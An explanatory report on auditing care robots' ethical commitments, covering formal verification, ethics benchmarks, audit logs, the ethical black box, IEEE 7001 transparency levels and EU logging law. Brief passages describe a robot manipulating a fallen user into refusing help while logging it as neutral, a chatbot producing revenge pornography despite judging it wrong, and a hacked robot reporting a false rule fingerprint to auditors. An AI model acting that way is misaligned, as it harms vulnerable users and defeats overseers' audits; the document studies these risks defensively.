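A counterexample can come from a conflict between requirements rather than a fault in the design. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked the dressing robot against four rules. It failed the rule on abandoned dressing, which gives the user two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. An engineer had added a separate requirement to call support within one minute of a fall. In the counterexample, the user falls, agrees to a call and then abandons dressing. The design requires the robot to call support within one minute, but the formal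 rule blocks the call for two minutes.

The plain-English rule about abandoned dressing does not require the robot to delay help after a fall. Its translation into tock-CSP introduces that restriction by blocking the call for help while the robot waits for the user's answer. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest relaxing the one-minute deadline or treating the two kinds of call as different events. The second option seems better for the user because it keeps the quick response to a fall. FDR cannot choose between them, so the researchers refer the choice to the stakeholders.

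### What a proof leaves open

A proof of conformance applies to a model. Calinescu and colleagues note that tools can generate the robot's code from a verified RoboChart design, which reduces the risk of errors from hand-coding. But the code runs on hardware whose batteries can fail and whose connections can drop. If the design assumes that a phone call connects within a minute, the proof does not show that it will.

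The model also limits which situations the checker considers. FDR needs a finite range for each number. If the range for temperature is 0 to 35°C, FDR would never test a rule that applies only above 35°C. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect that FDR can check a small enough model of the robot against individual rules, but FDR is not optimised for timed models. For larger designs, they suggest theorem proving, simulation or testing.

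Perception errors can make a robot fail its user without breaking the formal rule. If its fall detector misses one fall in twenty, the event "human on floor" never occurs in the robot's trace for those falls. The rule then never applies, so the trace complies even though the user is on the floor without help. Some measures, such as distress, are even less certain.

Drechsler and Plump make the same point about moral categories. Their program can correctly rank an honest recommendation above a manipulative one only if another component has already classified the second as manipulative. If a care robot nudged a fallen user into refusing help and its software recorded the nudge as a neutral question, the robot's decision could satisfy its formal rules and still be wrong.

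Learned components are harder to verify than explicit rules. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formal verification of systems that learn ethics purely from data might be beyond the methods then available. If a system learns explicit rules or a ranking of values, existing tools can check what it has learned. They suggest that a robot that adapts to its user could recheck its ethics against standard scenarios after each change and report any preference that seems to go against ordinary ethics. Getir Yaman and colleagues also hold that checks during development cannot fully verify a robot that keeps learning, and they plan to add checks that run while it works.

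### Testing where proof is unavailable

Engineers can test a learned system even when they cannot prove anything about it, but the evidence is weaker because tests cover only a sample of situations. If a robot passes all of 300 independent tests, and the tests resemble real use, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, though one failure in a hundred falls would still be serious.

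Testers also need a standard for deciding which answers are right. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match an ethicist's. This measures agreement with the chosen ethicist, so the same machine might fail when compared with a different one.

Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan reviewed existing tests in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026) and found no agreed standard for comparing systems. They knew of no machine-ethics benchmark for learning agents that anyone but its creators used. Ramanayake and Nallur have published a set of dilemmas for eldercare robots, but these would need converting into a form that a computer can use.

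Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan identify four questions that a benchmark has to answer:

- **What does it test?** Judging that an act is wrong differs from refusing to do it. A chatbot might correctly state that making revenge pornography is wrong and then make it on request. Most tests of language models cover only the judgement.
- **Who will act on the answer?** The right action for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same situation, so a test of advice does not necessarily apply to a robot that acts by itself.
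- **Which features of the situation matter?** Written dilemmas tell the system what its options are and which facts are relevant. A robot has to work these out from its sensors. The researchers also want systems to give reasons, so that a person who disagrees with a choice can see whether the system made it competently.
- **What counts as correct?** Cultures and individuals differ, so a benchmark should accept a range of answers where reasonable people disagree.

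Language models pose a further problem because developers keep changing them. A model with the same name may behave differently a few weeks later because its weights, safety policies or hidden instructions have changed. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan recommend recording the exact model version, date and settings for each test, then repeating the test later to measure any drift. If a care robot has downloaded new software since it was tested, the earlier result would be weak evidence of how it behaves now.

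They also argue that researchers have concentrated too much on dilemmas and too little on basic competence. They ask, for example, whether a household robot will leave its current task to respond to an emergency. The faulty ALMI design would have failed that test, and recognizing the failure would not have required settling a philosophical question.

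## Auditing a robot's commitments in use

An auditor has to use records to establish what a robot did in a particular home last month, because a proof made before deployment applies to a model of the robot. Suppose a manufacturer has told customers that its care robot respects the user's privacy. The auditor translates this commitment into rules that can be checked against log entries, counts how often the robot followed them, and uses the results to reach a finding about privacy.

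### From a commitment to a finding

The rules, log and figures in this example are invented. The two proxies are those that Townsend and colleagues chose for their dressing robot.

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Commitment | The robot respects the user's privacy |
| Principle | "Respect the user's privacy" |
| Proxies | Visual privacy and informational privacy |
| Rule for visual privacy | When the robot enters a room and the user is undressed, turn the camera off within 5 seconds, unless she is on the floor |
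| Events | RobotEntersRoom, CameraOff |
| Measures | userUndressed, userOnFloor |
| Log entries | 08:14:02: robot enters bedroom, userUndressed true, userOnFloor false. 08:14:19: camera off |
| Finding | The robot broke the rule, because it turned the camera off 12 seconds late |

Three more rules protect informational privacy:

- **Disclosure.** When someone asks for the user's health information, do not disclose it, unless she permits it.
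- **Deletion.** When the robot takes a picture, delete it within a minute, unless it shows a fall.
- **Screen.** When a visitor arrives, hide her health details on the robot's screen within 10 seconds, unless the visitor is her carer.

The auditor counts the results for 30 days. A rule is "excused" when its exception applied, so the last column leaves those cases out.

| Rule | Triggered | Excused | Kept | Broken | Compliance |
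|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 180 | 5 | 172 | 3 | 98.3% |
| Disclosure | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Deletion | 2,600 | 20 | 2,580 | 0 | 100% |
| Screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No figure |
| All rules | 2,792 | 30 | 2,759 | 3 | 99.9% |

The overall figure of 99.9% mostly reflects routine deletions. If the robot had left the camera on in all 175 cases where the camera rule required it to be off, the figure would still be 93.7%. The auditor should therefore report a separate figure for each rule.

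Averages over time can also hide failures. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compared four ways of training software agents on three ethical dilemmas in a simulated world. The agents' average results were indistinguishable, but only one method kept violations within the limit in effectively every episode. In the privacy example, the monthly figure would understate the harm to the user of three breaches in one morning, so the auditor should also report the worst day.

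The auditor should also check each of the five permitted disclosures for a recorded "yes" from the user before the robot gave out the information.

### Good figures that mislead

The robot never broke the screen rule, but the rule never triggered either. If the doorbell's own record shows nine visits that month, the robot missed all of them, perhaps because its person detector was faulty, and her health details may have been on the screen each time. The right finding for this rule is then "untested", which the auditor could reach only with evidence from outside the robot.

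A commitment can also lack a rule that implements it. Suppose the robot's microphone is always on and the manufacturer stores the recordings. None of the four rules covers sound, so the log shows no breach, although constant recording obviously threatens privacy. Records of normative goals, like those of Silva Junior and colleagues, help an auditor trace an existing rule back to its principle, but they cannot reveal a missing rule. To find the gap, the auditor can list everything the robot senses, stores and sends, and look for a rule that covers each item.

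The third problem is a misread measure. Suppose that when the user is undressed, the robot reads her as dressed 10% of the time, and that it never makes the opposite mistake. The camera rule then fails to trigger on those occasions, and the camera stays on. If none of the missed cases falls under the exception, the auditor can correct the figures like this:

1. The 180 recorded cases are 90% of the true number, so there were 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200.
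2. The robot missed 20 cases, which brings the number of breaches from 3 to 23.
3. The number of cases that required the camera to be off rises from 175 to 195.
4. True compliance is 172 ÷ 195, or 88.2%, instead of 98.3%.

The misreading rate is uncertain. If a tester tried 50 known cases and the robot got five wrong, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. True compliance could then be between about 76% and 95%. A larger test would narrow this range, but a longer log would not, because the log contains only what the robot believed.

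### The ethical black box

An audit like this depends on what the robot records. Winfield and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one in Bremner and colleagues' robot. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield restates their view that the law should require every robot to have one. The box would continuously record timestamped data on the robot's internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data.

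*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for the recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft suggests logging movements and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and user commands as they occur. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

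The draft provides only part of what the privacy audit needs:

| Needed for the audit | Provided by the draft standard |
|---|---|
| The time of each event | Required, from both the robot's clock and the recorder's |
| The measures the robot used, such as userUndressed | No specific field; raw sensor data are optional |
| The clause that applied | An optional decision code, with an optional reason |
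| The version of the rules in force | No specific field; the robot's version number is optional |
| Evidence that the recorder was working | No specific field |
| Protection against tampering | A checksum that detects accidental damage |

Manufacturers can define extra fields, so they could add the missing items. But the checksum is not cryptographic, so someone who altered a record could calculate a new one. Winfield (2022), who co-wrote the draft, describes it as incomplete in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* because it specifies only the data and their format.

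How often the robot logs its decisions also matters. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that his robots could change their decision every half second. One sometimes dithered between two "humans" in danger and saved neither. If it had logged a decision only every two seconds, the log would have missed three out of four decisions and might not have shown the dithering.

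Accident recorders also tend to keep too little data for a monthly audit. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may hold only 30 seconds. A care robot could keep detailed sensor data for a short time and a compact list of triggers, measures, responses and rule versions for much longer.

### Staged accidents

*Robot Accident Investigation* sets out how investigators could use such a recorder, with a fictional example. An elderly woman called Rose slips while standing on a chair, and a neighbour later finds her on the kitchen floor. Her care robot is wandering around the flat and has not called for help.

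The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its camera and other sensors were producing faulty data. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The log has no record of her fall.

The investigators link causes and effects using why-because analysis, which tests whether one event would have happened without another. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Frequent cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors, and the lost connection had cut off data from the sensors around the home. Counting breaches in the log would not have revealed this failure.

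RoboTIPS, a research project that included Winfield and Jirotka, used volunteers and a Pepper robot to stage a care-robot accident based on this story. It ran a pilot in April 2022 and the full version that July. The investigators, who did not know the scenario, inspected the scene, interviewed witnesses and read the log. Both times they correctly worked out the robot's role.

In February 2024 the project staged an accident with a powered exoskeleton that supports a worker's arms. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb et al., 2024) describes two incidents. In the first, a co-worker fell during a scuffle with the wearer. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed him. But a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators had low confidence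 in this finding.

In the second, the wearer was hurt while lifting a box. Every reading in the log had dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had indeed cut the power as part of the scenario. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous but acknowledge that a log full of zeros could also come from a faulty recorder, so they recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

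The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted software to plot it or play it back. They also wished they had read the log before interviewing the witnesses, so that they could have asked better questions. But they warned that reading the log first is also risky, because it can be persuasive but incomplete.

### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which IEEE later ratified, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). It has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In simplified form, the draft's levels for accident investigators are:

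| Level | Requirement for a robot |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

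For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. At level 3 the robot can answer "Why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "What would you do if…?". For instance, a user could ask in advance what the robot would do if she fell and refused help.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a robot with only a good manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to say only that a system complies, and want assessors to report the level for each group with the evidence. They give a fictional robot teddy bear level 2 for accident investigators because it has a data log, and level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot.

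These levels measure how much people can find out about a robot, not how well it behaves. A care robot could reach level 5 for investigators and still film its user all day, although the log would make this easier to prove.

The published work on the ethical black box and IEEE 7001 documents no audit of a robot in ordinary use. The investigations were staged, and the worked assessments concern fictional products. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment that used IEEE 7001 to design what a robot told people, not to audit the robot. Winfield wrote in 2022 that there had been almost no research on investigating robot accidents, and in 2025 that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use. There are therefore no field data on how often care robots break rules like the four above or misread the measures.

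### Assurance cases

An auditor still has to connect all this evidence to the original commitment, and can do so with a structured argument called an assurance case. The argument starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower claims that together support it, and attaches evidence to each one. Engineers have long used assurance cases to show that railways and nuclear plants are safe, and the same method can support an ethical claim.

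This is how it could work for the invented privacy audit:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot respects the user's privacy | The four claims below | Not supported |
| The rules cover the main threats to her privacy | Review of everything the robot senses, stores and sends | Fails: no rule covers sound |
| The robot follows the rules | Proofs about the design; 30-day log | Partly supported: three recorded breaches, and one rule untested |
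| The log is accurate | Tests of the measures; heartbeat entries | Fails: the robot misreads userUndressed 10% of the time |
| The robot used the approved rules | Record of rule versions | Supported, if the record is complete |

The argument shows that the manufacturer has to fix the problem with the microphone. A longer log with no breaches would strengthen only the second of the narrower claims, and the broad claim would still fail.

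An assurance case can also be persuasive without being sound, because the people who write it choose the narrower claims and may leave out an awkward one. If the manufacturer had omitted the claim about coverage, nobody reading the argument would have seen a problem with the microphone. An independent reviewer should therefore look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

### Logging duties in EU law

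As of December 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor the EU Machinery Regulation yet requires a care robot to log its decisions. The AI Act's logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise.

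Many of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published that July, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the regulation also removed AI in machinery from most of the Act's direct high-risk requirements, to avoid regulating the same product twice.

The Commission must instead write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions to carry over, including Article 19 of the AI Act and the Act's section on technical requirements, which contains Article 12. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these additions must apply from 2 August 2028.

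The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains two logging duties. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation: keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years | 20 January 2027 |
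| Machinery Regulation: if a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: automatic logs for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk requirements, carried over into the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |

The first date may be less firm than the others. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the clause with the five-year log requirement, because the relevant technical standards were not expected until late 2026.

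A robot might fall under more than one row. For example, if a care robot used emotion recognition to detect distress, that function could fall under the December 2027 date even though the rest of the robot counted as machinery.

The Machinery Regulation's two duties would not be enough for the privacy audit. They concern safety, so a manufacturer could comply without recording whether the robot turned off its camera. Their only purpose is to let manufacturers demonstrate conformity to national authorities, and they give the user no right to see the records.

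### Altered rules

Winfield's 2025 title suggests that people probably shouldn't build ethical robots. One reason for caution is that someone could alter a robot's ethical settings. If someone reversed the comparison in Winfield's consequence engine, so that it picked the most dangerous outcome instead of the safest, the robot would use its predictions to steer people into danger.

Alterations can also be legitimate, as when staff upload new rules to an enforcer. Others are accidental, since anyone who restates a rule may introduce an error. In Calinescu and colleagues' description of how ALMI would enforce the repaired rule about falls, the robot makes no call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies. The description omits the rule's condition that the user is responsive. This is probably shorthand, but a programmer who followed it literally would restore the original fault,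 and the robot would not call for help if the user were unconscious.

An auditor therefore has to check which rules were in force at the time. In the camera example, the robot turned the camera off 17 seconds after entering the bedroom. That delay breaks a five-second limit, but it would comply if someone had raised the limit to 30 seconds the week before. The auditor would then have to ask who approved the change and whether the new limit still protected the user's privacy.

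Manufacturers can make it easier to check that a robot is running its approved rules by giving each approved set a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The robot would log the fingerprint of its current rules at regular intervals, and the auditor would compare the logged fingerprints with the approved one. The Machinery Regulation's five-year log serves a similar purpose for safety software.

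A hacked robot could still report the old fingerprint while following different rules. The one-way connection in the draft standard doesn't prevent this, because the recorder stores whatever the robot sends. So auditors should also test the robot's behaviour, for example by staging a fall and refusing help. In June 2023, RoboTIPS ran an investigation in which a virus had changed the behaviour of a girl's robotic dog. The investigators identified the cause by combining the black box data with witnesses' accounts.

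This answers the objection only in part. Checks can reveal that someone has altered a robot, but possibly not until it has harmed somebody.

### Harm that builds up over time

Another objection is that each of a robot's actions can pass its own check against the rules while the whole sequence causes unacceptable harm over time. Stewart calls this "ethical non-closure" in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*.

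He illustrates it with a three-stage hiring process. At each stage, a protected group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the majority's. If the ratio is exactly 80% every time, each stage passes. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which fails the same test. This can happen with any threshold below 100%.

A care robot could do something similar with permitted disclosures. Suppose the user's daughter asks whether her mother has eaten, whether she has taken her tablets, and later whether she went out. The user permits each answer, so the robot follows the disclosure rule every time. But after a month, the daughter has a detailed record of her mother's daily life, which her mother never agreed to share.

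Stewart suggests three conditions under which checking individual actions may be enough:

- The auditor can see everything that affects whether an action complies, including anything relevant in the system's memory.
- The verdicts on the individual actions determine the verdict on the whole sequence.
- Adding a compliant action to an acceptable sequence never makes it unacceptable.

The daughter's questions violate the last condition because one more permitted answer can turn occasional news into surveillance. They also violate the second because 30 answers given to 30 different people would not produce the same diary.

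One reply is that designers can write rules about sequences of actions. For example, a rule could require the robot, after three disclosures to the same person in a week, to remind the user what it has already shared and ask whether to continue. An auditor could check this rule from the log like any other. The formal methods described earlier can handle such rules because they already examine traces rather than isolated actions. The objection therefore applies only to audits that check each action separately.

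But someone has to anticipate which totals matter and over what period. Stewart points out that some harms take longer to appear than any period an auditor fixes in advance. He presents his argument as a conceptual framework, without new experiments. One of his two cases is an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their health. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than other patients with the same risk score. Researchers could detect this only by comparing many decisions. Stewart acknowledges that the case is not a pure example of his theory, because the proxy was also flawed.

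### Logs that invade privacy

An auditor needs longer and more detailed logs to detect harm that builds up, but these logs can invade the user's privacy. At the draft standard's suggested rate of one camera image every ten seconds, a robot would store 8,640 images a day. If the recorder kept them for more than a minute, almost all of them would violate the deletion rule in the example. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in their account of IEEE P7001 that transparency can conflict with privacy.

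One remedy is to record less. Their fictional hospital cleaning robot logs its decisions but no personal data. A care robot has to record some personal data, because its rules depend on facts about the user, but it could log "userUndressed: true" without keeping the picture. The auditor could then check whether the robot responded correctly to its reading, but not whether the reading was right. The manufacturer could estimate how often the robot misreads a situation by testing it with volunteers instead of filming the user. Even without pictures, the log would show when the user gets dressed and who visits her, so it would still need protection.

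Manufacturers can also restrict access to the data. In an example from the IEEE draft, an assessor verifies that a medical system encrypts patient information and shows it only to a limited list of providers. A care robot could keep the detailed data on board and overwrite it after a day, unless an accident or complaint gave a reason to preserve it.

Stewart proposes letting users see what a system has stored and inferred about them, learn when this affects its behaviour, and delete particular memories. He considers the first of these highly feasible, but he is much less confident that a system can be prevented from working out deleted information from what remains.

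Deletion can also destroy evidence. If the user erased the entry for 08:14, the auditor could no longer show that the robot had left the camera on. The robot could keep an anonymous count of breaches and a note that she had deleted an entry, but not the entry's contents. The manufacturer should not have the same power, because it has an interest in hiding the breach.
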